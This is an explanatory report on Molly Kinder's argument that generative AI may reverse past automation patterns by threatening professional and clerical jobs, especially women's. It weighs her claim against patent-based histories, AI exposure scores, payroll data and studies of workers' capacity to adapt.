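# Molly Kinder's argument that generative AI reverses automation's pattern toward white-collar and women's work

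## What Kinder claims and which pattern she says is reversed

Molly Kinder is a US labor policy researcher who studies how generative AI, software that produces text, code and images on request, will change work. She argues that it threatens different workers than earlier machines did. Factory automation took jobs mostly from men without college degrees. In her account, generative AI mainly affects people who work at a computer. They include lawyers, analysts and consultants, as well as clerical workers such as secretaries, payroll clerks and customer service staff, who are mostly women.

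Before turning to generative AI, Kinder studied low-wage work, including that of grocery and care workers during the pandemic, at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Dozens of cities and counties cited her research when they ordered higher pay for frontline staff, according to IAPP's biography *Molly Kinder*. She then led a Brookings project on generative AI for three years. The project's opening statement, published in October 2024, was *Generative AI, the American worker, and the future of work* (Kinder, de Souza Briggs and colleagues, 2024). It uses data from OpenAI to sort more than a thousand occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could speed up, and describes generative AI as "a stark break" from earlier technologies.

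In the autumn of 2025, Kinder and researchers at the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research center, looked for signs of AI's effects in employment data and found that the labor market had barely changed. Without waiting for clearer data, she told the interviewer Allison, in *What Deindustrialization Did to Men, AI May Do to Women*, that 2026 would be her "year of solutions." In May she published "The Messy Middle," an essay that began as a memo to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. It describes a period, possibly decades long, between today's mostly intact job market and a future in which machines can do nearly everything. In her account, most jobs survive that period, but the losses are concentrated in some of the most desirable ones.

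The next month she announced in an interview, Platformer's *How to help knowledge workers who lose their jobs to AI*, that she was leaving Brookings to start an organization devoted to the AI transition. The published text does not name the organization. In October, Neely (2026), in *People are not interchangeable units in an AI workforce redesign (Molly Kinder)*, summarized her later essay "Enough with the Human Claw Machine," in which she attacks the idea that one can pick people out of shrinking occupations and drop them into whatever jobs remain.

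### What computers did to the office

Kinder thinks generative AI is reversing a pattern economists call skill-biased technological change, in which technology raises demand for educated workers relative to other workers, as computers did from about 1980.

The usual explanation is that conventional computer programs follow explicit rules, so they can take over tasks that someone can write down as rules. These "routine" tasks can be manual, like assembly, or mental, like filing and basic bookkeeping. Such programs cannot decide which lawsuit to settle or how to run a department, but they give the people who make those decisions faster calculations and better records. Those people then get more done in an hour, so employers want more of them. Kinder and colleagues list manual accounting, production and food preparation as work that lost out in this process, and managerial decisions, complex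 analysis and creative work as work that gained.

Kinder often illustrates the earlier pattern with a 1980s law office that had one lawyer and one legal secretary. The secretary did the typing, scheduling and dictation. Computers replaced much of that work and made the lawyer more productive and more sought after. Kinder told Platformer that in her own work before ChatGPT, "the computer didn't do my job. My brain did my job."

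Kinder relies on a chart by the economists David Deming and Lawrence Summers that shows how American employment was divided among broad occupations over about 150 years. Farming's share shrinks for a century. The shares of blue-collar work and of office and administrative support rise and then fall, while the share of professional and managerial work climbs throughout. Kinder writes that she would like to draw the next stretch of the chart, with the professional share falling for the first time in a century. The chart doesn't show what caused these changes, and trade and schooling shaped them as well as machines. But it shows how unusual a lasting decline in professional work would be.

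### If thinking becomes cheap

Language models can do things that nobody managed to reduce to rules, such as drafting an argument, analyzing a pile of documents or writing a program. If they do these well enough that firms can use them for thinking they used to hire graduates to do, graduates' skills will stop being scarce, and the pay that depended on scarcity will come under pressure. Lawyers would then be in roughly the position legal secretaries were in forty years ago. Kinder describes this by saying that AI may "commoditize" cognition, making expert thinking a standard good that anyone can buy cheaply.

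Kinder sees more than one way this could hurt workers. A law or consulting firm might keep its partners but stop hiring most of the junior staff who review documents and prepare drafts. Or a job might remain, but with lower requirements and lower pay. Doctors have told her about an untrained person who performed an ultrasound with guidance from an AI system. Ultrasound work normally requires a year of study after high school and pays $85,000.

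Kinder presents all of this as a prediction that follows if AI substitutes for mental work that earlier technology complemented. She calls it a forward-looking claim, "not yet a measurement," and cites her own research with Yale, which found no widespread displacement of knowledge workers.

Cheaper legal work could attract so many new clients that firms end up hiring more lawyers. Economists associate this effect with William Stanley Jevons, who observed in the nineteenth century that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. Kinder calls this effect the strongest counterargument and accepts that it has sometimes happened, but she says no one can count on it.

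### Education and sex are separate claims

Kinder's reversal includes a claim about education and pay and a claim about gender, and the first is more secure. If the mechanism holds, the break with the past on education and pay is clear, because professionals gained from computers but would now lose ground to people who work with their hands.

The reversal is much less clear for women. Machines displaced many of them before language models existed. Automatic telephone exchanges replaced switchboard operators, and word processing replaced typing pools. Kinder herself has documented "huge declines" in secretaries and similar jobs since 1980. The 2024 report acknowledges that technology has hollowed out clerical jobs for decades and warns that generative AI "could accelerate these trends," which would continue the old pattern rather than reverse it.

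### Two centuries of patents

The most thorough check on both claims is a study by four finance scholars, Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Technology and Labor Markets*. Kinder discussed it with two of them, Dimitris Papanikolaou and Lawrence Schmidt, on a Brookings podcast, Eberly, Kinder and colleagues (2025), in *What jobs will be most affected by AI?*

The study starts from the text of patents issued between 1836 and 2024. Its authors had a language model list the tasks of every census occupation in each decade from 1850 to 2010, about fourteen per occupation. Where official job descriptions existed, they checked the lists against them. Software then converted each patent summary and each task into a string of numbers that represents its meaning, which makes it possible to compute how similar any two texts are. A patent counts as relevant to a task if their similarity falls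 in roughly the top 5 percent. The share of a period's patents that are relevant to a task is the task's *patent exposure*. (This differs from exposure in Kinder's work, which is the share of a job's tasks that an AI system could speed up substantially.)

Two numbers then describe an occupation. If it has *J* tasks and *e*ⱼ is the patent exposure of task *j*, they are:

- mean exposure: *m* = (1/*J*) Σ *e*ⱼ
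- concentration: *C* = (1/*J*) Σ (*e*ⱼ − *m*)²

An invented example of two jobs with four tasks each shows why both the mean and the concentration matter. In the first job, 5 percent of patents bear on every task. In the second, 20 percent bear on one task and none on the other three. The mean is 5 percent in both, but concentration is zero in the first job and 0.0075 in the second. The first worker competes with machines on every task, while the second can hand over one task and spend the time on the rest. On the podcast, Kinder recognized this difference from her law office, where computers did basically all of the secretary's work and only parts of the lawyer's.

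Census data from 1850 to 2020 fit this account. When an occupation's mean exposure was one standard deviation higher, its employment growth over the following decade was 11 to 13 percentage points lower. When its exposure was one standard deviation more concentrated, growth was 6 to 7 points higher. Inventors might have targeted occupations that were already changing for other reasons, so Liu and colleagues also used earlier breakthroughs in other fields of technology to predict the flow of patents, and the estimates hardly changed. The estimates are weak for the decades around 1900, when census job categories were unreliable, and Liu and colleagues concentrate on the period after 1910.

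They used these estimates to calculate how far technology shifted employment from some kinds of occupation to others. The table gives the gap in annual growth of employment shares, in percentage points.

| Comparison | Actual gap, 1910–2020 | Due to technology | Actual gap, 1980–2020 | Due to technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most educated fifth of occupations over least educated fifth | 3.1 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
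| Professionals, managers and technicians over production, transport and construction | 2.1 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Low-paid services over production, transport and construction | 1.7 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Fifth with the most women over fifth with the fewest | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

The education pattern matches the past that Kinder describes, but it began earlier. She had thought skill bias began around the middle of the century, and said on the podcast that the earlier start surprised her. The pay pattern matches her description less closely, because low-paid services also gained on production work. Technology therefore shrank the middle of the pay scale rather than simply favoring the top.

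Papanikolaou added that, in the study's basic framework, technology always substitutes for workers at some task, which changes how one should read Kinder's mechanism. Lawyers benefited because machines took over part of their work and left them time for the rest. If that is right, knowing that a language model can do some legal thinking is not enough to predict what will happen to lawyers' jobs, which depends on whether it can do most of their work or only a few tasks.

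### How women gained while clerks lost

The last row of the table seems to contradict what Kinder says about clerical work. Occupations with many women grew more than those with few, and technology accounts for about half of the difference. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Turning Back the Clock on the Job Market?* (2026), published by the business school where three of the authors work, lists clerical and administrative jobs among those that benefited during the twentieth century.

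Much of the answer is timing, because an average over the whole period combines the long expansion of office work with its later decline. Between 1910 and 1970, patents related to mental tasks were associated with rising employment in the occupations concerned. Calculating machines, for instance, helped accountants prepare balance sheets. In the study's later window, from 1960 to 2020, the association was negative, probably because software had begun to do routine mental work by itself. Patents related to mental tasks also grew from roughly 8 percent of all patents in 1850 to about 36 percent by 2010, according to NBER's *Technological Advance and Labor Demand*, a short account of the same research.

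Sorting occupations by their share of women also hides the decline in clerical work, because it groups clerks with nurses and teachers. Nurses and teachers spend much of the day dealing with people, and the study finds no systematic link between patents on interpersonal tasks and employment. Schmidt told Kinder that clerical work "gets hammered" in the data, but that growth in jobs requiring education and personal contact outweighed it. All the figures are relative, so an occupation can also lose workers and still gain relative to factory work that is shrinking faster.

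Papanikolaou pointed out that the study tracks jobs rather than individual women. Kinder's explanation for women's resilience is that they entered college in huge numbers in the 1980s and 1990s, for reasons that had little to do with computers, and so were ready for the growing number of professional jobs. That is plausible, though the rise in college enrollment would have done little to help a 50-year-old secretary.

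### The projected reversal

Liu and colleagues project AI's effects by assuming that it can perform any cognitive task that takes less than a year of training to learn, and that tasks requiring one to five years are half exposed. They also assume that the cost of AI falls by 14 percent a year for a decade, the rate at which computers became cheaper between 1984 and 2015. In their model, relative demand shifts away from clerical, technical and managerial work and toward occupations with less education, lower pay and fewer women, which partly reverses the trends of the last century. Kellogg Insight reports that the steepest fall comes in jobs that need an average level of education, which fits the clerical part of Kinder's case better than the professional part.

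This supports Kinder less than the matching conclusions suggest, because anyone who assumes that AI replaces quickly learned mental work will find that jobs full of such work lose. As a check, the authors substituted task scores from researchers at OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania, but the 2024 Brookings report relies on the same source. On the podcast, Papanikolaou called the projection the "most speculative" part of the paper and described it as a series of what-ifs.

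The assumption about experience is debatable too. In the historical data, new technology hurt older workers' employment most, but in this projection work that takes years to learn is protected. When Kinder asked whether AI might instead hit the young, Schmidt guessed "a little bit of both."

Kinder's argument projects that clerical work, long a major source of jobs for women, will keep shrinking, as it has for decades. The reversal is in professional work, where many women found better jobs as clerical jobs disappeared, and which would now decline too. If both decline together, the next generation of women will lose the route to better jobs that college offered.

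## What exposure scores measure and whether they predict job losses

Kinder's figures on who is exposed to generative AI start from work at OpenAI. In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) judged whether a language model could at least halve the time needed for each task in about a thousand American occupations, with no loss of quality. They wanted to know where the technology might be useful and did not predict how fast employers would adopt it. They counted a task as exposed whether the model would replace the worker or help.

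### From tasks to a score

The tasks come from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, which lists 19,265 of them. Eloundou and colleagues used three labels:

- *Not exposed*: a model would save less than half the time or make the result worse. Repairing factory equipment is an example.
- *Directly exposed*: a chatbot alone would halve the time, as in translating a text or summarizing a document of moderate length.
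- *Exposed with added software*: a chatbot alone would not be enough, but one can easily imagine a program built on it that would. One example is a tool that gathers all earlier cases in an area of law and drafts research memos.

Human labelers and GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, labeled the tasks separately. The human labelers were annotators who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI, along with the researchers, so they knew the models better than they knew most of the jobs.

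If an occupation has *n* tasks, of which *d* are directly exposed and *s* are exposed with added software, its midrange score is

(*d* + ½*s*) / *n*

Leaving out *s* gives a lower bound, and counting it in full gives an upper bound. (Some of the calculations also give double weight to tasks that O\*NET considers central to the job.)

Survey researchers scored near the top when people labeled the tasks, with a lower bound of 75.0 percent and a midrange score of 84.4 percent. Those numbers fit an occupation with 16 tasks, of which 12 are directly exposed, three are exposed only with added software and one is not exposed. The lower bound is then 12/16, and the midrange score, which counts each software-dependent task as half, is (12 + 1.5)/16. If all the tasks take equally long and AI halves the time for the 15 exposed ones, the researcher still needs more than half of the original hours, so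 the score does not mean that a machine could do 84 percent of the work.

Because of the half weight, an occupation in which every task needed software that nobody had built yet would score 50 percent, even though a chatbot alone could not halve the time any of those tasks took.

### The Brookings figures

Kinder and colleagues applied GPT-4's labels and the midrange formula to the American workforce. They found that more than 30 percent of workers are in occupations where generative AI could affect at least half of the tasks, and about 85 percent are in occupations where it could affect at least a tenth. Eloundou and colleagues' main estimates, which rely on human labels, were lower, at 19 and 80 percent.

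The figure for half of the tasks is 36 percent among women and 25 percent among men. These figures are consistent with the overall number, because if women are 47 percent of workers, the average is 0.47 × 36 + 0.53 × 25, or about 30 percent.

Computer work, business and finance, engineering and office support all have high exposure, and manual work has little. Teachers and nurses are in between. AI could save them substantial time on about a third of their tasks, such as keeping records, but would hardly change a physical examination.

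Kinder and colleagues then tried to distinguish tasks that AI could take over from tasks it could help workers do. They labeled a task "more likely to automate" if it had high exposure and, by OpenAI's estimates, a high likelihood that GPT-4 could complete it without human oversight. Five sectors stood out on this measure, including office and administrative support, which employs nearly 19 million people. The label describes what is technically feasible, so it doesn't show that any employer has automated the task or plans to.

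In an appendix, Kinder and colleagues describe their results as "rough-draft speculation." They warn that exposure scores often overstate the effect on jobs, because legal risks, privacy concerns and customers' preferences slow adoption. But the scores can also be too low. A fashion model's listed tasks include applying makeup and wearing costumes, which a chatbot can't do, yet a retailer can replace the model with generated pictures. The scores also leave out job quality and any new occupations AI creates.

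Microsoft, Google, the chipmaker Nvidia and the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organization, helped fund the report. Pamela Mishkin of OpenAI, who helped create the scores, supplied data and advice. The four companies benefit if people believe AI can do a great deal, which is a reason to look for independent checks.

### What has changed since GPT-4

The 2023 instructions describe a model that can take in about 2,000 words and has no information about the past year unless the user supplies it. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) rewrote them for a system that plans, browses the web and uses ordinary office software through the worker's own accounts. They had seven openly available models relabel the tasks. They gave each model recent news and research about the task and required it to identify which step takes most of the time.

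GPT-4 had labeled 13.5 percent of tasks as directly exposed and 41.4 percent as needing added software or the ability to handle images. Six of the seven newer models found more direct exposure than GPT-4, but they put only 12 to 24 percent of tasks in the group needing added tools. Some tools that people had to imagine in 2023 are now part of the standard product, which would explain part of the shift. The instructions and the raters also changed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of progress in AI. The newer raters were fairly small models, which may have underestimated what the largest ones can do.

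The result about the half weight is more important. The table shows how many million US workers are in occupations that score above 50 percent.

| Weight on tasks that need added software or image abilities | GPT-4's labels, 2023 | Newer models' labels, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 |

With the labels Kinder used, the number of exposed workers ranges from 5.5 to 74.1 million, depending on a weight that Eloundou and colleagues chose by judgment. Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data could determine this weight, because it reflects how much credit to give software that does not exist yet. With the newer labels, the count depends much less on the weight, and more than twice as many workers are exposed without any added software. So "30 percent of workers" is a reasonable midpoint, but it isn't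 a measurement.

### Whose use of AI counts

Other measures are based on what people do with AI. Mouchel and colleagues made a second version of their index by fitting it to usage records from Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. In that version, legal work rises from 49 to 60 percent, while office support falls well below its 2023 score. This would strengthen Kinder's case about professionals but weaken her case about clerks.

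Records of use have their own bias, though, as Yin and Ogut (2026) show in *Who Uses AI?*. Computer and mathematical occupations account for 32 percent of consumer conversations with Claude but 3.4 percent of American jobs, while food preparation accounts for 0.7 percent of conversations and 8.8 percent of jobs. A score built from these conversations therefore partly measures who has started using Claude.

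Yin and Ogut correct for this by dividing each occupation's exposure score by the ratio of its share of conversations to its share of employment. On the figures above, this would cut scores for computing jobs to about a ninth and multiply those for food preparation by about 13. They applied the correction to a measure by two Anthropic researchers that combines OpenAI's task labels with data on Claude use. Statistical assistants, programmers and actuaries were among the most exposed occupations before the correction, but customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers ranked highest after it.

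Yin told a reporter that the most affected jobs "are secretaries, are routine clerks," in The Star's *Forget coders. The real AI threat is in the back office*, a reprint of a New York Times article that also quotes Kinder. That claim goes somewhat further than the calculation supports. The three occupations now at the top are there partly because they employ so many people. Yin and Ogut point out that their correction would turn a measure based only on conversation shares into a list of occupations by number of workers. The new ranking is better at showing where most exposed workers are than which of them are most likely to lose their jobs.

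This criticism applies to studies that estimate AI's effect on employment from records of chatbot use. Kinder's 2024 figures use no such records, so it does not apply to them either. In Yin and Ogut's estimates, the correction removed 93 percent of the apparent effect when the scores came from the Anthropic measure and 42 percent when they came from Microsoft's Copilot.

### Levanon's test against employment data

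If high exposure led to job losses, the most exposed occupations would be shrinking, or at least growing more slowly than others. The labor economist Gad Levanon tested this in 2026 with federal payroll data from about 1.1 million workplaces. An occupation can shrink just because its industry is shrinking, so he compared each occupation's growth with average growth in the industries that employ it. He then compared the results for 2023–25 with two exposure measures across 29 groups of white-collar occupations.

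One measure, by Eloundou and colleagues, starts from tasks. The other, an index by Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans, links what AI systems can do to the human abilities that each occupation requires. When Eloundou and colleagues compared their scores with several earlier measures at once, they found little connection with the Felten index.

Neither measure predicted which jobs shrank. The correlation with employment growth was +0.28 for the Felten index and +0.05 for Eloundou and colleagues' scores, while a useful predictor of job losses would have a clearly negative correlation. With only 29 groups, chance could explain any correlation between about −0.37 and +0.37. The test therefore rules out a strong negative relationship but not a weak one, and it isn't evidence that exposure helps employment.

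The employment figures behind the correlations are more informative. They give growth in percent per year, after the adjustment for industry.

| Occupation | 2015–19 | 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | +3.2 | −4.2 |
| Information and record clerks | +0.8 | −4.4 |
| Secretaries | −2.5 | +0.9 |
| Lawyers | +1.8 | +2.5 |
| Engineers | +1.6 | +2.9 |
| Operations specialties managers | +4.7 | +5.5 |

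Levanon explains the pattern by what he calls codifiability, the degree to which a job can be reduced to a process that others can specify and check. If software takes over a records clerk's codifiable tasks, little of the job is left. A manager who hands over the same share of tasks still has to persuade people and answer for the results, a responsibility that task lists leave out. He finds the same division within professions. The number of programmers, who write code to someone else's specification, is falling, while the number of developers, who design the software, is still growing.

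This resembles what Liu and colleagues found in two centuries of patents, where workers did better if technology affected only some of their tasks. But Levanon gives no codifiability scores for individual occupations, so nobody can test his idea the way he tested the other two measures. Secretaries don't fit the idea easily. He suggests that earlier technology had already removed their routine tasks and left the ones that need judgment, but he concedes that he came up with this explanation after seeing the numbers.

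Levanon's adjustment works only for occupations spread over several industries, so it covers 46 percent of employment and leaves out most of health care and education. He is also careful about the cause of the decline. White-collar hiring slowed generally in the same years, and his method can't show that the decline began when generative AI arrived. His data also can't rule out one reader's explanation, that companies hired too many customer service and office staff between 2020 and 2022 and were now correcting the mistake.

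Clerical work is shrinking, as Kinder's "more likely to automate" label would suggest. But most of the professions whose decline would reverse automation's pattern of the last century are growing, some of them faster than before.

### The study with the Yale Budget Lab

In a study with the Yale Budget Lab, Kinder and her coauthors examined whether the labor market as a whole had begun to change faster. They compared how quickly the distribution of workers among occupations changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with the pace in similar periods after the arrival of computers and the internet. The mix changed slightly faster after ChatGPT's release, but the acceleration had begun before it, according to their Brookings summary, *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*.

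They also divided occupations into those with high, medium and low exposure. The share of workers in each group stayed steady, and unemployed people were no more likely than before to come from exposed occupations. According to the summary, the method might miss small effects but would clearly detect large ones.

Later updates have not changed the conclusion. One that Fortune (2026) quoted in February still found mostly stability, and the October 14 update again found no connection between AI use and either employment or unemployment (EconoTimes, *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*, 2026).

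Levanon's figures suggest one way a study could miss job losses. Clerks and managers can both have high exposure scores, so if the number of clerks falls while the number of managers rises, total employment in highly exposed occupations may hardly change. He argues that when a study finds no link between exposure and employment, the reason may be a weakness in the scores. That is a fair criticism of the Yale study's comparison by exposure group, but it doesn't affect the other half of the study, which tracks the occupational mix directly, without exposure scores.

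Unemployment figures can also miss lost jobs, because a company can reduce its number of clerks by not replacing those who leave, without laying anyone off. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that AI's effects may be appearing as slower hiring. The evidence on new workers is mixed. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found a 16 percent relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations, but *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026.

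### Tasks, jobs and demand

James Manyika, a senior executive at Google, objects that automating tasks is not the same as automating jobs. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how far an occupation can be broken down into tasks, and that their analysis would largely fail if most work isn't done that way. Kinder and her Yale coauthors write that AI can already outperform doctors in radiology, yet radiologists are busier and better paid than ever, an example that supports Manyika's objection.

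They answer that the danger may lie in how companies reorganize work. An employee who uses a chatbot speeds up single tasks and usually keeps the job, but a company can also redesign a whole process so that it needs far fewer people. They cite Anthropic's records, in which about half of the use of the Claude chatbot helped people with work they were still doing themselves, while business customers who built Claude into their own software used it to automate in 77 percent of tasks. These figures show that companies are trying to automate, which exposure scores don't measure. They don't show how many jobs are involved, since an automated task may have taken someone only ten minutes a week.

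The other objection is the Jevons effect, growth in demand as services get cheaper, which Kinder won't count on. If AI halved the time for tasks that make up half of a job, each unit of output would need 75 percent of the earlier labor, and customers would have to buy a third more for employment to stay the same. If AI did those tasks entirely by itself, they would have to buy twice as much as before.

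Such growth is easier to imagine in law than in payroll. Many people go without a lawyer because of the cost, but a company with 200 employees needs 200 paychecks a month, however little they cost to prepare. Jung Ho Choi, an accounting professor at Stanford, told the New York Times that companies may see the back office as a "cost centre." A company that does will probably take cheaper payroll work as a saving.

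## Clerical jobs held by women and the comparison with lost factory jobs

If companies cut jobs in payroll and other office work to save money, many of the people who lose them will be women without college degrees. Kinder wrote about these women in *The Invisible Disruption*, a June 2026 essay. She fears that AI could do to women with a high school education what deindustrialization, the long loss of factory jobs to machines and foreign competition, did to men with the same schooling. Most of those men ended up in worse jobs or stopped working.

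Kinder's argument depends on four premises: millions of women hold clerical jobs, these are the best jobs they can get without a degree, AI can do much of the work, and the routes that earlier clerical workers took to other good jobs are closing. If clerical jobs were no better than the alternatives, losing them would do little harm, and if the other routes stayed open, women could move to other good jobs as they did before.

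### What a clerical job is worth

Office and administrative support is the country's largest occupational group, and just under three quarters of its nearly 19 million workers are women. The country has 3.2 million secretaries and administrative assistants but 1.7 million software engineers, and about twice as many bookkeepers as lawyers.

Only about 60 percent of these workers have the education Kinder describes, which is at most a high school diploma or a year of college. If that share is the same for women as for men, her argument concerns about 8 million women. That happens to match the 8 million factory jobs she told Allison the country lost over three decades.

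Kinder shows what these women stand to lose by comparing a bookkeeper with a cashier.

| | Bookkeeper | Cashier |
|---|---|---|
| Median pay | about $49,000 | about $32,000 |
| Hours | regular weekdays | unpredictable, often nights and weekends |
| Physical strain | mostly seated, rarely lifts more than ten pounds | on her feet all day |
| Promotion | possible through experience, without a degree | almost none |

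A bookkeeper who became a cashier would lose $17,000 a year, about a third of her pay. If she retrained as a nursing assistant, a job that pays about $40,000 by Kinder's figure, she would lose $9,000 a year, but the work would be much harder on her body.

Kinder's example of promotion is "Diane," a 65-year-old who started in a typing pool and rose over 45 years to office administrator at a financial firm. When she divorced in her late forties, she could live on her own salary. She told Kinder she didn't think she could have done that as a waitress or home health aide. Mark Muro, an economist at Brookings, calls jobs in the middle of such careers "gateways." The Star describes a receptionist who moves to customer service for slightly better pay and from there to human resources or management. If AI removed the customer service job, the receptionist would lose this route to promotion even though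 nobody had automated her own job.

### Where clerical workers used to go

Around 1970 nearly a third of working women had clerical jobs, and by 2023 that share had halved. Kinder thinks the decline did limited damage because women had other jobs to move into, and she worries that AI is now removing most of those options.

One was customer service, because companies still needed people to talk to customers as paperwork disappeared. The number of customer service representatives grew from almost none in the 1950s to nearly 3 million. Diane's firm has begun replacing its phone lines with chat windows, and Levanon's payroll figures show these jobs declining after years of growth. A commenter on Kinder's essay objected that representatives also sell and make decisions, and that earlier technology increased the demand for call centers. Demand could increase again, but the recent figures are more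 consistent with Kinder's argument.

The evidence that college is closing as a route is weaker. College would stop being a route only if AI also reduced professional employment, as Kinder predicts, but most professions are still growing.

Health care is the third route, and Kinder expects it to keep growing because patients need human contact and skilled hands. But she questions whether one sector can take in everyone and whether its jobs pay enough. Home care is adding jobs faster than any other occupation, yet home care workers have told her that they ration their medication and fear losing their homes. She also told Allison that AI-based training could help a working mother become a registered nurse. Health care may offer enough jobs, but it is unclear how many will be as good as the office jobs they replace.

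The premise that AI can do clerical work rests on the exposure scores. Other countries show a similar pattern. The ILO, the United Nations' labor agency, found in 2026 that 29 percent of female-dominated occupations were exposed to generative AI, compared with 16 percent of male-dominated ones.

### How far the factory comparison holds

While the country lost 8 million factory jobs, it created about five times as many other jobs. Kinder argues that these were often worse or unsuitable for the men who needed them. She is therefore not predicting mass unemployment among women, and high job totals don't refute her argument. To test her concern directly, researchers would have to follow displaced clerks into their next jobs and compare pay, hours and benefits.

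So far women are not leaving work the way many male factory workers did. *Women hold more U.S. jobs than men* (Arshad, 2026) reports that women account for nearly all of the country's recent job growth, while men keep leaving the labor force.

Geography is the clearest difference between the two cases. A factory closure could take away a large share of a town's jobs at once, and local shops then lost customers, whereas clerical workers are spread across the country. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, calculated the share of workers in 927 metropolitan and smaller urban areas who had both high exposure to AI and poor prospects of recovering from job loss. In nine out of ten areas, the share was between 3.1 and 5.2 percent. The highest shares were in college towns and state capitals, where universities and government offices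 employ many clerks.

This should make recovery easier, because displaced workers lose more pay where local employment is weak, and a clerk in a town with a healthy economy can look for work at other employers. But she can't escape the problem by moving, because other towns will be cutting the same jobs.

Retirements could account for much of the decline in clerical jobs. Kinder reports that nearly 40 percent of clerical workers are over 55. If all of them retired within twelve years and employers replaced none of them, clerical employment would shrink by about 4 percent a year without layoffs. Younger women who would otherwise have been hired would lose out. The better comparison would then be with the sons of factory workers, who grew up expecting plant jobs that no longer existed.

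The economist Eliza Forsythe told the New York Times that AI will probably create jobs too, and warned against "just focusing on what are we losing." Her research on earlier office automation supports part of this objection. In *Computerization of White Collar Jobs*, Dillender and Forsythe (2022) studied job advertisements from 2007 and from 2010 to 2016. When firms adopted new office software, they asked applicants for more skills and added higher-level tasks to the job. A one-standard-deviation increase in local use of such software reduced office-support employment by about 1 percentage point and raised the wages of college graduates in those jobs by more than 3 percent.

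Total employment rose, but most of the gains went to college-educated women. Forsythe is therefore right that job losses in one occupation are weak evidence about the whole economy. But her results also suggest that the women Kinder worries about gained the least last time.

### Who could recover from losing an office job

Exposure scores don't show how badly a layoff would hurt. A marketing manager and a secretary can have the same score, but the manager probably has more savings and more jobs to choose from. In January 2026, researchers from Brookings and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization, tried to measure this difference. Kinder was not among them. Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, call it adaptive capacity. They calculate it for 356 occupations from four things:

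- *Savings*: the typical worker's wealth, leaving out homes, vehicles and businesses and subtracting unsecured debt.
- *Skills*: how closely the occupation's skills match those of other occupations, giving more weight to large and growing ones.
- *Location*: how many jobs there are per square mile where its workers live.
- *Age*: the share of workers aged 55 or older, which lowers the score. After the 2008 recession, displaced workers aged 55 to 64 were about 16 percentage points less likely to find new work than those aged 35 to 44.

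For each component, *z* is the number of standard deviations by which an occupation is above or below the average. The index is

*A* = ¼ (*z* for savings + *z* for skills + *z* for location − *z* for age)

The researchers then convert *A* to a percentile. Secretaries are at the 14th percentile, so the average secretary is better placed to recover than 14 percent of American workers.

| Occupation | Exposure (%) | Adaptive capacity (percentile) | Workers |
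|---|---|---|---|
| Secretaries, except legal, medical and executive | 59 | 14 | 1.7 million |
| Payroll and timekeeping clerks | 50 | 15 | 157,000 |
| General office clerks | 50 | 22 | 2.5 million |
| Medical secretaries | 62 | 23 | 831,000 |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 58 | 30 | 965,000 |
| Financial and investment analysts | 50 | 99 | 341,000 |
| Marketing managers | 60 | 100 | 385,000 |

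About 37.1 million people work in the most exposed quarter of the job market. Of these, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average capacity to adapt, and 6.1 million are in occupations in the bottom quarter for that capacity. About 5.2 million of the 6.1 million, or 86 percent, are women.

These results support Kinder's concern for clerical women, but for a much smaller group than the 19 million in her essay. Office clerks, secretaries and medical secretaries account for about 5 million of the 6.1 million. Bookkeepers and customer service representatives, two of her main examples, are not in the group. The total also depends on how one builds the index, since another version of Manning and Aguirre's paper gives 3.3 million. An occupation's average also hides large differences, such as those between a 30-year-old secretary in Chicago and a 60-year-old one in a small town.

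The 26.5 million are a challenge to Kinder's fears for professionals. If AI displaced lawyers, analysts and managers, most of them would have savings and skills that other employers want. But the skills measure assumes that those other jobs will still exist. Suppose an analyst could move to either of two occupations of equal size. One is very similar to the old job, with a match of 0.9, and will shrink by 20 percent. The other has a match of 0.5 and will grow by 20 percent. The analyst's skills score is then

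(0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1.2) / (0.8 + 1.2) = 0.66

If AI instead shrank the similar occupation by 80 percent, the score would fall to 0.56. The researchers used official growth projections and evidence from local layoffs. They warn that their index may mislead if AI hits several related occupations at once, as Kinder expects it to in knowledge work. The index is good evidence that professionals could survive scattered layoffs, but weaker evidence about the broad decline she fears.

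### Men and women in exposed jobs since 2023

The Pew Research Center's *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations* (Smith, 2026) compares average employment in 2017–19 with average employment from January 2023 to June 2026 for both men and women. It leaves out 2020–22, when the pandemic disrupted employment.

Pew scored 480 occupations by how much of their important work generative AI could do or assist with. The scores run from 0, for the least exposed occupation, to 3.5. Fingerlakes1.com's *Men see stronger job growth than women in AI-exposed occupations, Pew finds* (2026) lists construction laborers at 0.70, bank tellers at 1.64 and accountants at 3.09. These scores are not percentages of tasks, so they are not directly comparable with Kinder's numbers.

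The table shows how much employment growth changed with each additional point of exposure, as Adkins (2026) reports in *Women's jobs show greater vulnerability to AI than men's*.

| Education | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| High school diploma or less | +8.8% | −9.5% |
| Some college | +3.6% | −6.0% |
| Four-year degree or more | +0.8% | +0.7% |
| All workers | +6.3% | +0.2% |

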